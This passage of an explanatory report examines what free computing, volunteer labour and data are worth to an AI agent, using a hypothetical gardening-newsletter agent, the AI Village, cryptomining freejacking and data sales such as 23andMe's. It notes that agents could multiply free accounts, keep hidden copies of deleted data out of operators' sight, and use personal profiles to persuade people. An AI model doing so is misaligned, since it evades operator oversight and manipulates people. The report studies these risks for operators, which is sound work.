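The estimates differ by a factor of 11, mostly because the number of people who worked is unknown. Sign-ups overstate labor because filling in a form takes a few seconds, while cleaning a park takes an afternoon. Some people who turn up leave early or spend part of the time waiting for instructions. Attendance can also exceed sign-ups. This seems to have happened at a party in June 2025, when the agents found eight sign-ups two days beforehand and 23 people came. But the cleanup was outdoor work in February.

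Valuing volunteers' work by its result instead of their time can give a different figure. The City of Champaign's *Ashland Park HOA Holds Neighborhood Cleanup Event* (2025) describes a cleanup in Illinois where nine volunteers collected 12 bags of trash. The homeowners' association that organised it estimated that each such cleanup saves it about $1,700. If the volunteers worked for two hours each, which is a guess, their time would be worth $626 at the Independent Sector rate. The association's estimate is nearly three times as high, perhaps because it is based on what a contractor would charge. The city also supplied the tools, gloves and snacks, so the result didn't come from the volunteers' time alone.

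None of these figures measures the value to the agent. The people who cleaned a park improved the park, and the agents gained some email addresses and perhaps some goodwill. The newsletter's moderators, however, keep the newsletter running. If each of the 12 gave an hour a week, they would supply 52 hours a month, worth about $1,800 at the Independent Sector rate, or 18 times the agent's monthly budget. An operator might still prefer to count the hours without pricing them. American election law doesn't price volunteers' unpaid time either, since it exempts that time from the limits on contributions.

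It's unclear how long such help would last, because novelty may explain much of it. People who came to Dolores Park in 2025 could say they had been at what the organisers called the first event ever organised by AI. Only 15 people came to the 2026 event, although the agents were more capable and the organisers also gave them a budget of $1,000 and a week of Larissa Schiavo's time. She offered the agents two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one they chose, did the shopping and ran the evening.

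Two events are too few to draw a firm conclusion, especially since the agents had almost five weeks to organise the first and less than a week to organise the second. But charity donations to the AI Village fell over the same period, and Tekofsky partly blames fading novelty for that too.

Many of the helpers may also have come from the project's own audience. In 2025, after the organisers had closed the chat to the public, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, counts this among the agents' nearly autonomous achievements but adds that the project's viewers often served as their audience and customers. A gardening newsletter wouldn't start with viewers curious about what an AI would do, and its moderators would have to keep answering complaints about spam and slug pellets long after the novelty of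 an AI editor had worn off.

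## How much computing can an agent get without paying?

An agent with one free account at each of three providers can get computing worth about $44 a month. A fourth account, at a service that lends out graphics processors, could bring the total to between $109 and $449, depending on how one prices the processors. These providers automatically record how much computing each account uses, whereas nobody recorded how long volunteers worked for the AI Village's agents.

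### Where free computing comes from

Most of the computing an agent can get without paying comes from the free tiers of four kinds of service. Cloud hosts provide a small server that can run around the clock. Code-building services run a program's tests whenever its code changes. Notebook services let people write and run code in a web page, sometimes on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that suits AI work. Model interfaces take requests from other software and return an AI model's answers. The newsletter agent could put its website on a free server and draft its forum posts through a free model interface.

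Cloud companies also give credits, which work like gift vouchers. Google Cloud gives each new customer $300 to spend within 90 days. That equals the newsletter agent's budget for three months, but each customer gets it only once. Start-ups and researchers can often apply for larger credits. An agent could fill in the application, but it would need a real business or research project to qualify.

Supporters can also donate computing by lending a machine or paying the agent's model bill. Truth Terminal's list of requests to Marc Andreessen included a better processor, but he sent bitcoin. An agent needs followers or goodwill to get such donations, and they last only as long as the donor stays interested.

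An agent with a good reputation can also get computing through other people's projects. Anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can use GitHub Actions, GitHub's code-building service, there. GitHub charges the time to the repository's owner, no matter who started the run. So an agent that earns write access to a project can also use the project's allowance, presumably for the project's own work.

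### What the free allowances are worth

The table gives an estimated price for each of four free allowances, based on what the same provider or a similar one charges for use beyond the allowance. The figures are for one account at each provider over a 30-day month.

| Free allowance | As of | Price of the paid equivalent | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions: 2,000 minutes a month | August 2026 | $0.006 a minute | $12.00 |
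| Oracle server: 1,500 core-hours and 9,000 gigabyte-hours of memory a month | July 2026 | $0.01 and $0.0015 an hour | $28.50 |
| Cloudflare AI models: 10,000 "Neurons" a day | August 2026 | $0.011 per 1,000 | $3.30 |
| *Total without a GPU* | | | *$43.80* |
| Kaggle notebooks: 30 GPU-hours a week | September 2026 | $0.50 to $3.12 an hour | $65 to $406 |
| *Total* | | | *$109 to $449* |

Oracle's allowance is enough to run a server with two processor cores and 12 GB of memory all month. The prices come from Oracle's *Arm-Based Compute*. Cloudflare measures the computing that an AI model uses in its own unit, the Neuron.

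The Kaggle row is much less certain. AIMultiple reports that Kaggle, a data-science site, typically allows 30 GPU-hours a week, in sessions of up to 12 hours. The $3.12 is GitHub's hourly price for a Linux machine with a GPU. That is probably too high for Kaggle's NVIDIA T4s, an old model that Google Cloud plans to withdraw in August 2027. The 50 cents is a guess at the rent for such an old chip.

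The table also omits Anthropic's free hours of code execution, described earlier, which would add $77.50. It also leaves out the 120 core-hours a month that GitHub gives each personal account on Codespaces, an online programming environment. GitHub doesn't count Actions minutes on standard machines in public repositories, so the $12 applies only to private repositories.

Some providers limit the number of requests instead of the amount of computing, which makes their allowances harder to price. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, allows 50 free requests a day, according to a list on Mintlify. A request the size of the forum post priced earlier, which reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500, would cost 0.14 cents at Cloudflare's price for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone run. A month's allowance of such requests would be worth about $2. If each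 request read 100,000 tokens instead, the allowance would be worth about $53.

OpenRouter raises the limit to 1,000 requests a day for anyone who has ever bought $10 of credits, even if they have since spent them. The $10 counts toward a dollar cap only in the month of the purchase, but the agent keeps the larger allowance afterwards. A month of that allowance would be worth about $43 in short requests.

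These prices can overstate what free computing is worth to a particular agent. An agent that runs a gardening newsletter has little use for a GPU, so 130 free GPU-hours a month save it nothing.

Cloudflare's $3.30, the smallest amount in the table, may matter most to the newsletter. It covers about 22 forum posts a day written by Kimi K2.6, one of the most expensive text models on Cloudflare's price list, or 77 a day by gpt-oss-120b. Nine a day would already stand out on a gardening forum. So even with a dollar cap of $0, an agent running on one of these models could post more than most forums would welcome. This weakens the argument that a cap limits followers and reputation by limiting the agent's effort.

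### Why providers limit accounts as well as use

The value of free computing grows in proportion to the number of accounts:

total value = number of accounts × allowance per account × price

Ten sets of the three accounts without a GPU would be worth $438 a month, and 1,000 sets would be worth $43,800. If a provider halves the allowance, anyone who can open twice as many accounts can still get the same amount of computing. A limit on use therefore works only if the provider also limits how many accounts one person or company can have.

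Cryptocurrency miners have tested on a large scale how much computing they can get without paying. Miners earn new coins by running calculations for a cryptocurrency's network. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes an operation that Morin and her colleagues at the security company Sysdig named Purpleurchin. According to TechTarget, they found more than 30 free accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on the cloud host Heroku and 900 on the code-building service Buddy.

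Sysdig estimated that each account cost GitHub $15 a month and cost Heroku, Buddy and the other providers $7 to $10, according to Vumetric's *Purpleurchin cryptocurrency miners spotted scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts* (2022). Multiplied by the number of accounts, these estimates come to about $21,000 to $29,000 a month. That may be too high, since an idle machine costs its owner less than the list price and Sysdig sells protection against this kind of abuse.

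Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking* reports that the mining would not have been profitable if the miners had paid for the computing. It is unclear how much less they earned than the computing would have cost, but a coin worth $1 was a gain to them even if it used $10 of Heroku's computing. So free computing can turn into money quickly, but mining is a very wasteful way to do it, and the provider bears the loss.

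In 2023 Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed the operation to a group based in South Africa. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* calls the use of free or trial computing to mine cryptocurrency *freejacking*. The group had created more than 130,000 accounts on Heroku, GitHub, the cloud host Togglebox and other platforms, according to SC Magazine.

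Sysdig counted the accounts it had found in use, while Unit 42 counted every account the group had created, many of which had presumably expired or been closed. The gap between the counts therefore doesn't mean the operation had grown more than fortyfold since Sysdig's report. For the same reason, the monthly loss was almost certainly far less than $910,000, which is 130,000 accounts multiplied by $7. But even Sysdig's smaller count shows that modest allowances can add up to a serious expense when one group holds thousands of them.

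### Free tiers in 2026

Providers already had some defenses in 2022. Computing reports that they used CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out software) and asked free users for credit card details. The rules now in force limit accounts in several ways:

- Kaggle requires a verified phone number before an account can use a GPU, as the programming course fast.ai explains on its page *Kaggle*.
- OpenRouter tells customers that opening more accounts won't raise their limits, because it manages capacity across all of them.
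- Google applies the limits on its Gemini models to a whole project, so creating more access keys within the project doesn't help.
- GitHub stops an account without a valid payment method when it reaches its allowance.

The last of these rules also affects the dollar cap. If the account has a payment method, GitHub can charge for minutes beyond the first 2,000, and those charges count toward any cap that covers the operator's GitHub bill. The first 2,000 minutes don't count toward the cap because they are free.

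Some free allowances have also shrunk. InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026) reports that Oracle halved the compute limits on its free server on 15 June 2026. The old allowance was worth $57 a month at Oracle's prices.

Google doesn't publish the limits for free use of its Gemini models, but shows them to logged-in users. *Gemini 3.8 Flash Free Tier 20 RPD Is Too Limited for Practical Evaluation*, a user's complaint on Google's developer forum, gives the limit for Gemini 3.8 Flash as 20 requests a day and mentions 500 for the lighter Flash-Lite. An agent that needs ten requests to publish a post through a web browser could publish two posts a day with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reply in an earlier thread, *Reached the Rate Limit AGAIN*, gave the limit for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as 250 requests a day, but the two models differ, so the lower limit for the newer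 one isn't simply a cut.

It's hard to say how much of this is a response to mining. In an older post on NVIDIA's developer site, Kaggle's staff said their work against mining let them keep offering GPUs to legitimate users. Oracle made no announcement. Demand for AI may explain as much as abuse does, since providers could perhaps have sold the GPU-hours they give away.

Oracle's change also shows how suddenly an agent can lose free computing. If a free account exceeded the new limit, Oracle shut down its servers until the owner reduced their size. Some users learned of the change only when their servers stopped. If the newsletter's website had been on one of those servers, it would have gone offline without warning.

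Oracle's support staff told some customers with pay-as-you-go accounts that they could keep the larger server at no charge. The official documentation did not include this exception, and a customer whose old server stopped might not have been able to create another of the same size.

### Why an agent can't save computing for later

Free computing differs from the other five resources because the unused part expires. GitHub renews its 2,000 free Actions minutes at the start of each month, Kaggle renews its GPU-hours every week, and Cloudflare resets its free allowance every day at midnight UTC. An agent that uses no Actions minutes for a year still has only 2,000 at the end, whereas an agent allowed to save $12 a month would have $144.

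In the terms used earlier, a free allowance is a flow, and unlike a following, it can't build up into a stock. An agent can keep its accounts, and OpenRouter's larger limit lasts, but these only entitle it to the next allowance.

A daily limit does more to prevent sudden bursts of activity than a monthly limit of the same total size. An agent could use all 2,000 of its Actions minutes on the first day of the month, for example to process a large set of files. It can't use a month's worth of Cloudflare's allowance in one day, because it gets 10,000 Neurons each day and unused ones don't carry over.

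An agent can keep what it produces with free computing. If the newsletter agent used Cloudflare's allowance to write and publish 22 posts a day for 90 days, it would have 1,980 posts. On the 91st day it would still have only one day's allowance, but the posts would remain online and could keep attracting subscribers. The agent could also use a free server to build its contact list of seed sellers, then keep the list after losing the server. Providers give away some storage for such results. Kaggle, for example, saves up to 20 GB of a notebook's files.

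An operator who worries about what an agent can accomplish with free computing has to look at the posts, code and data the agent makes with it. Limiting the computing itself is much simpler, because the provider already counts it in a fixed unit without relying on the agent. GitHub can email the account's owner when 90% of the monthly allowance has been used, and OpenRouter lets software look up how many free requests remain that day.

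This makes free computing the easiest of the six resources to count and the hardest to accumulate. The operator still has to know about every account the agent uses, since GitHub can't report the agent's activity at Oracle.

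## What is data worth to the agent that holds it?

The newsletter agent's contact list is one of four kinds of data it might hold.

| Kind of data | In the newsletter example | Who else can get it | Why it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of public pages | Seed catalogues and old forum threads | Anyone | Sellers change their prices and stock |
| Records of the agent's own dealings | What each reader asked, and which issues they opened | Hardly anyone | Readers' interests change |
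| Contact lists | Growers, seed sellers and local clubs | Anyone willing to compile one | People change jobs and addresses |
| Knowledge of how a market or organisation works | Seed sellers settle their advertising budgets in January | People in the trade | Sellers change their habits |

Copies of public pages give the agent the least advantage, because a rival newsletter can make the same copies in an afternoon. The agent's own dealings are much harder to reproduce, because a rival would have to attract the same readers and wait for them to write in. The knowledge in the last row fits in one sentence, though it may have come from fifty separate emails.

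### Why data doesn't behave like money

An agent can write to everyone on a contact list and still have the list, whereas money is gone once it is spent. Economists call data *nonrival*, meaning that one use leaves just as much for the next. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) builds a model of the economy around this property. Many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once, so society may gain when data spreads widely. But a firm may keep its data to itself for fear that a rival will use it to take over the market.

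Data can also lose value as more people get it. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026) notes that a non-exclusive licence may be worth less each time the owner grants another one. Suppose a list of seed sellers is worth $500 to a garden-supply firm if its competitors don't have it, and $150 if they do. Selling the list to three firms brings in at most $450, so the operator would earn more by selling it once and promising not to sell it again. But the buyer can't easily check that promise, so a cautious one will offer closer to $150. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) cites research that calls this problem "data dilution".

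Using a contact list too often can also reduce its value. Seed sellers who hear from the agent every week may stop answering, even though every address on the list still works.

### A decision that makes data worth $30

Suppose the newsletter agent can publish a printed guide to dahlias. The guide will earn $100 if enough readers want it and lose $60 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The agent can also drop the idea at no cost. Without any information about demand, it should publish, because on average it can expect to gain

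0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $60 = $20

Now suppose the agent's records of what readers ask for show for certain whether the guide will sell. The agent publishes only when it will, and can expect

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

The records are therefore worth $30 to this agent. They are worth nothing to someone who has no such decision to make, unless they can be sold to a person who does. In slides for a 2020 talk, Jones and Tonetti explain that their model treats data as something that improves a product and leaves out this kind of value, which comes from making better-informed decisions.

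Real records are rarely certain. If they point the right way with probability p, and the agent follows them, they are worth

0.5 × (100p − 60(1−p)) − 20 = 80p − 50 dollars

At 80% accuracy the data is worth $14. At 62.5% it is worth nothing, and below that the agent does better to ignore the records and publish anyway. Data that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, even though it is better than a coin toss, because it should never change the decision.

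This also shows how quickly data can lose value with age. Suppose the records are 90% accurate when new and lose five percentage points a month. They are worth $22 at first, $14 after two months, $6 after four months and nothing after six. Economic models often use a smoother decline. In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021), for example, old data loses value at a set rate while firms keep reusing it.

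An operator can't value an agent's data by adding up the value of each data set. Suppose the agent has two sets of records, each 80% accurate and worth $14 alone. Together they are worth well under $28. If one is a copy of the other, the pair is still worth $14. If their errors are independent, the pair is worth only $17.20, because the second set changes the decision only when the first is evidence against publishing and the second is evidence for it.

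Data sets that don't overlap can also be worth more together than apart. Two sets that are each 60% accurate are worth nothing separately, but if their errors are independent, they are worth $2.80 together. The agent has enough reason to drop the guide only when both sets indicate that it shouldn't publish.

### What buyers have paid

In practice, companies have sold data about millions of people, but usually along with something else. 23andMe, which tests people's DNA from a saliva sample, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its co-founder Anne Wojcicki set up a nonprofit, TTAM Research Institute, to buy it. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion*, TTAM offered $305 million for a company with about 13 million customers, or

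$305 million / 13 million = $23.46 per customer

The auction had opened a month earlier at $52 million, or $4 per customer. Regeneron, a drug company, had then bid $256 million, or almost $20 per customer. The data hardly changed in that month, so even a competitive auction gives only a rough idea of what data is worth.

None of these bids was for data alone. The purchase included the testing service, a research business and a telehealth company (23andMe, 2025). 23andMe's lawyers and bankers had declined to comment on the value of the customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Bankrupt 23andMe's DNA Data Gets Sale Nod as Concerns Linger* (2025). The data could be worth more than the $23.46, because TTAM was also taking on a business that was losing money. TTAM may also have bid more than other buyers would because its founder wanted her company back.

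RadioShack, an electronics chain, went bankrupt in 2015 and offered for sale 67 million of its roughly 117 million customer records. Each had a full name and postal address, and about 8.3 million also had an email address, according to CIO's *RadioShack, US states reach agreement on sale of customer data*. The investment firm Standard General paid $26.2 million for a package that included the records and the company's name and trademarks. Even if the entire payment had been for the records, that would be only 39 cents per record.

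The records may have been worth much less. Fort Worth Business Press' *RadioShack's sale of customer data could be unlawful, FTC says* describes the whole $26.2 million as the price of the name and intellectual property. After state attorneys general objected, a settlement limited the buyer to email addresses from the last two years and, for other customer information, 7 of the 170 fields RadioShack had collected. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2015) gives the same price after the settlement, so the buyer doesn't seem to have minded losing the other 163 fields much, unless it had expected to lose them.

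Data lacks a separate price partly because regulators discourage selling it separately. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, recommended that RadioShack sell customers' information only together with other assets.

Reddit's licences come closer to a price for data alone. In February 2024, Google agreed to pay $60 million a year for Reddit's content, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). The $70 million a year often given for OpenAI's licence is less certain. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI may pay Reddit $70M for licensing deal* explains that somebody reached that figure by taking 10% of Reddit's revenue as the total for AI licences and subtracting Google's $60 million.

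The two licences brought in about $140 million in 2025 and are due for renewal in 2026, Asianet Newsable reports. Reddit earned $39 million from data licensing in the first quarter of 2026, about 6% of its revenue, according to Quartz (2026). Nearly all of this money pays for a steady supply of new posts and permission to use them. An agent that has copied 10,000 old threads from a gardening forum has neither to sell.

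At RadioShack's 39 cents per record, the newsletter's 8,000 subscriber records would sell for about $3,100, far less than the $20,000 a month they would be worth at PhoneDog's rate. A list can sell for little because the buyer gets the addresses but not the readers' trust in the newsletter.

### What privacy law allows

Whoever sells an agent's data also needs the right to sell it. When 23andMe proposed selling its customers' data, the attorneys general of more than 30 states objected. *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025) argued that each customer first had to give express, informed consent. Texas law, for instance, gives people an exclusive property right in their genetic data, and in Florida selling someone's DNA results without consent can be a felony.

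23andMe replied that its privacy policy had warned customers since 2007 that their information might be included if the company was sold. It argued that bankruptcy law therefore let it disregard the state restrictions. Judge Brian Walsh of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri rejected that argument. He pointed out that it would also let a bankrupt streaming service sell its subscribers' viewing histories even where a state had forbidden it.

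Walsh nevertheless approved the sale, which 23andMe had restructured. The company would move its data and other assets to a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The same employees would manage the data under the same privacy policy, and customers could still delete their accounts, as about 1.9 million had done since the bankruptcy began. He wrote that this "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense" (Ruwitch, 2025, *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe*). California asked a higher court to halt the sale, but the court refused, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented 23andMe.

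A mailing list usually has less protection than DNA, but its owner's promises still matter. RadioShack had promised customers that it wouldn't sell their data, and the FTC objected on the basis of those promises. The Texas Attorney General's Office announced that the company would destroy most of its consumer data and that the buyer would have to follow RadioShack's privacy policy. If the newsletter's sign-up page promises never to share email addresses, the operator may be liable when the agent shares them, even if nobody told the agent about the promise.

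Limits on selling data also have a cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains what Jones and Tonetti's model implies under three sets of rules:

- If firms own the data they collect, they share too little of it.
- If consumers own it and can easily sell it to many firms, the result is close to the best possible.
- If the government bans sales, people can be worse off than under either of the other rules, because they gain privacy but lose much of the benefit of shared data.

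Like the second set, India's data protection law gives people control over their data, mainly by requiring their consent. But the conclusions hold only within the model, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre, points out that they depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry.

### Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

An agent can also use data without selling it. The dahlia guide was one example, and tailoring messages to a reader's age, politics or worries is another. In most experiments so far, tailored messages are only slightly more persuasive than the same text sent to everybody.

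*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, AI models tried to change participants' views on political issues. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The researchers trained others on earlier conversations and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. Personal data moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

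Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave Claude a similar instruction in the experiment where it raised more money than professional canvassers.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. Participants read six short posts, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could give any part of a 10-cent bonus to the charities. Some posts addressed people who shared the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some addressed people with the opposite profile, and some addressed a general audience.

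In the first experiment, with 658 people, the fitted posts raised no more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, the fitted posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, against 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused the AI-written posts and changed only the human-written posts and the participants, so it's unclear whether its result would hold for an agent writing its own appeals.

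In both experiments, posts aimed at the wrong profile did worse than posts fitted to the reader. Data can therefore do harm if the agent trusts it too much. In the dahlia example, unreliable records were at worst worthless, but only because the agent knew how accurate they were and could ignore them. An agent with an old or mistaken profile of a reader may not know that the profile is wrong.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a much larger effect, citing a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues. In its account, personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a persuader who had no personal data, enough to turn an even chance into about 64%. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment as a comparison between GPT-4 with personal data and human debaters. If so, the 81.2% includes any advantage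 GPT-4 already had over humans, so it can't be the effect of the data alone.

Most other results are small. In the Reddit experiment, tailored replies did barely better than untailored ones. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites work by Argyle and colleagues, who found only modest gains over a well-written generic message. There is also little research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

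Most of these experiments gave the AI a few facts from a questionnaire, whereas an agent that has dealt with somebody for months may have much more information about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to this situation by having 992 people discuss relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the models had a memory of earlier conversations, some had a profile based on a questionnaire, and some had no information about the person.

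How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on whether the model had any information about them. Personalisation had some effect on what people disclosed and how they took advice. But the study lasted only five days and didn't test whether the AI could persuade anyone to give money or change a political view.

All of these experiments also leave out choosing whom to write to, which may be the best use of personal data. The researchers chose the participants, so the AI could not pick the people most likely to agree. The newsletter agent could offer its dahlia guide only to the 200 readers who have asked about dahlias. A generic message would probably sell better to them than a carefully tailored one would to 200 readers chosen at random.

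### Records an operator may not find

An operator can't count or delete an agent's data without knowing where it is. A contact list in a spreadsheet is easy to find, but the agent's memory may hold the same information in a form that a search would miss.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues shows how this can happen. For the models that remembered earlier conversations, software wrote a new summary of everything so far at the end of each day and added it to the next day's instructions. For the models with a questionnaire profile, another AI model turned the scores into ordinary phrases. Four out of five on one scale became "often stays on task", so a search for the original score would not find it.

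Suppose the newsletter agent has a note that "the dahlia grower from Leeds is recovering from surgery and prefers short replies". The note contains no name or email address, but anyone who knows the newsletter's readers could probably tell who she is. If she asks the newsletter to delete her data, the operator may remove her from the mailing list and miss the note. After the agent has rewritten its summary thirty times, it may be impossible to tell which conversation a sentence came from.

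Copies make the problem worse. An operator who takes $100 out of an agent's wallet knows the agent has $100 less, but one who deletes a contact list can't be sure the agent hasn't saved a copy in one of its free accounts. An operator can reduce the risk by making the agent keep its memory in one place where staff can read it. When somebody asks for deletion, staff can discard the old summary and have the agent write a new one from the remaining records.

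## How do accounting, election and tax rules treat things that have no price?

Accounting, election and tax rules all work in money, but they have long had to deal with things that nobody bought. An accountant following international rules would leave the newsletter's contact list off the balance sheet (the statement of what a business owns and owes), even if the operator had found every copy. But if the operator gave the list to a candidate for the US Congress, the campaign would have to count it toward a legal limit in dollars.

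### Why a firm can't record its own good name

In accounting, *goodwill* means the part of a business's value that accountants can't trace to any particular asset, not people's readiness to do unpaid favors. That value can come from the business's standing with customers or how well its staff work together.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies follow in the European Union and many other countries. Its *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), known as IAS 38, forbids a firm to record accounting goodwill, brands, publishing titles or customer lists that it developed itself.

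One reason is that nobody can work out what these things cost. Accountants normally record a new asset at its cost, but a firm can't separate what it spent on a customer list from what it spent on developing the whole business. The newsletter agent would have the same problem. It spent 1.1 cents on a forum answer that helped a gardener, added to the agent's record and perhaps brought in a subscriber, and it couldn't work out how much of that money to count as the cost of the subscriber list.

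Solving that problem wouldn't help an operator much. The operator would record the list at no more than $300, because the agent spent only $300 in three months. At the rate PhoneDog claimed for its followers, the same list would be worth $20,000 a month.

The other reason is that a firm must control an asset to record it, which under IAS 38 means being able to obtain the benefits and keep other people from them. Loyal customers can shop elsewhere and skilled staff can resign, so a firm usually can't record either. But if firms buy and sell similar customer relationships, giving them a market price, the IASB accepts those sales as evidence of control, even though the customers are still free to leave.

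Money spent on winning customers appears in the accounts as an expense. The committee that interprets the standards considered a drug company that bought refrigerators, air conditioners and watches to give to doctors. The company has to treat these gifts as an expense as soon as it owns them, even if they are still in a warehouse, because their only use is to build brands and customer relationships that it can't record. Similarly, the newsletter agent's ledger shows the $300 spent but not the readers gained.

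### What changes when somebody buys the firm

A separate standard, IFRS 3, applies when one firm buys another. The buyer records the assets it can identify at their fair value, which is what they would sell for. These include brand names and customer relationships that the seller developed itself and therefore couldn't record, according to IFRS Community's *Accounting for Business Combinations (IFRS 3)*. Accounting goodwill is the amount the buyer paid above the value of the identifiable assets after subtracting the acquired firm's debts. IFRS Library's *IFRS 3* (2025) gives a longer formula that also covers buyers who already owned part of the firm.

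If the price is $10 million and the identifiable net assets are worth $6 million, then

goodwill = $10 million − $6 million = $4 million

Suppose $1 million of the $6 million is a customer list that the seller built. The buyer's books now show $5 million of assets that weren't on the seller's books the day before: the list and $4 million of goodwill. They appear because two parties agreed on a price, even though the customers haven't changed. Goodwill is what remains after subtraction, so it may include a mistake in the price as well as the value of a reputation. If a founder overpays because she wants her company back, the excess also becomes goodwill.

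The same kind of subtraction can put a price on access, such as a stock exchange listing. Some companies get listed by acquiring a shell company, which has a listing and some cash but no real business. According to the IFRS Foundation, if the company issues shares worth more than the shell's net assets, it has paid the difference for the listing. If it issues $10 million in shares for a shell with $8 million in net assets, the listing cost $2 million. The company records this as an expense because it can't separate the listing from itself and sell it.

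These rules can make similar businesses look different. For example, two newsletters might each have 8,000 subscribers. If one bought its list at RadioShack's price of 39 cents per record, its balance sheet shows an asset of $3,120. If the other built its own list, its balance sheet shows no asset for it. The balance sheets would show which newsletter bought its list, but not which has more loyal readers.

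Still, letting firms price their own reputations would probably be worse. Managers would have a reason to choose high figures, and investors would have no easy way to check them.

### Donated work at American charities

Under the accounting rule ASC 958-605, charities in the United States record volunteers' work as income in two cases. The first is when the work creates or improves an asset, such as a building. The second is when the work needs special skills, is done by somebody who has them, and replaces something the charity would typically have had to buy.

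If volunteers build a shed for a community garden, the garden records the value of their work in its accounts. It also records the value of an electrician's work if she repairs its lights for free. It records nothing if she spends the same amount of time handing out seedlings.

If the gardening newsletter were a charity, it would probably leave its 12 moderators' work out of its accounts, though that work might be worth about $1,800 a month at the average value of a volunteer hour. It would probably include the work of a professional programmer who rebuilt its website for free. The rule covers work that the charity can find a market price for and would otherwise have had to pay for. Charities must still describe the activities that volunteers supported, including work they didn't price, so a reader could learn about the moderators without seeing a dollar figure.

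### Free printing and free evenings

American election law also assigns a dollar value to some gifts and ignores others, but it limits the total. For the election cycle ending on 3 November 2026, an individual may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election (Stoetzer, 2025, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*).

That limit would be easy to avoid if it covered only money. *The Law of a ‘Thing of Value’* (2019), a summary by Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), explains that a contribution can be money or "anything of value" given to influence a federal election. Under eCFR's *§ 100.52 Gift, subscription, loan, advance or deposit of money*, a campaign values free goods at the "usual and normal charge", which is their price in the market where people ordinarily buy them. If the supplier gives a discount, the contribution is the amount of the discount.

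Suppose a self-employed printer gives a candidate $5,000 worth of leaflets for one election. He has exceeded the $3,500 contribution limit by $1,500. If he charges the candidate $2,000 for the leaflets, he has contributed the remaining $3,000, which is within the limit.

Mailing lists also count. The newsletter's own list is recorded at no value on the operator's balance sheet, but a campaign that received it as a gift would have to find out what similar lists sell for.

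Volunteers' time, however, doesn't count as a contribution under eCFR's *§ 100.74 Uncompensated services by volunteers*, so a supporter who works 500 hours for a candidate has contributed $0. At the $34.79 an hour mentioned earlier, her time would be worth $17,395, almost five times the contribution limit. The campaign doesn't have to report her time either, according to FEC's *Volunteer activity*.

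The exemption applies only if nobody pays the volunteer. If she works for the campaign during hours her employer pays for, the employer has generally made a contribution. The first $1,000 she spends per candidate, per election, on food, drink and invitations for a campaign event in her home doesn't count as a contribution. Unpaid individuals can also send emails and run websites for a candidate without restriction, but the exemption doesn't cover paying a website to carry an advertisement.

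One campaign created ten million blockchain tokens to reward its volunteers. *AO 2019-08* (Smith, 2019) explains that the FEC regarded the tokens as souvenirs because they had no monetary value and nobody could sell them. Tokens with a market price, such as Truth Terminal's GOAT, would presumably have counted as pay.

### Elton John plays for free

In April 2008 the British singer Elton John performed in New York for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The campaign paid for the venue and his travel, but he took no fee. The concert sold 5,000 tickets and raised more than $2.5 million, according to the Federal Election Commission.

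Foreigners may not contribute to American campaigns. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, complained that John had made a valuable in-kind contribution. The FEC decided that he was a volunteer and closed the case.

The complaint has some merit. More than 700 people would have to give today's maximum to match the $2.5 million John raised in one evening. The exemption helps candidates whose supporters have fame, rare skills or plenty of free time, but not candidates whose supporters have only money. However, the $2.5 million came from ticket buyers, and the law limited how much each of them could give.

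Deciding what counts as volunteering is also hard. *“Things of Value” and the Foreign Contribution Ban* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes how the FEC stopped a foreign artist from donating a painting to a campaign in 1981. In Elton John's case, the FEC distinguished his service from the artist's painting, but it abandoned that distinction in 2014.

The internet exemption has caused a larger dispute. A complaint about the 2016 election alleged that a political committee spent almost $6 million in coordination with Clinton's campaign and that neither reported this as a contribution. FEC commissioners later voted to draft a rule defining more clearly which expenses the exemption covers.

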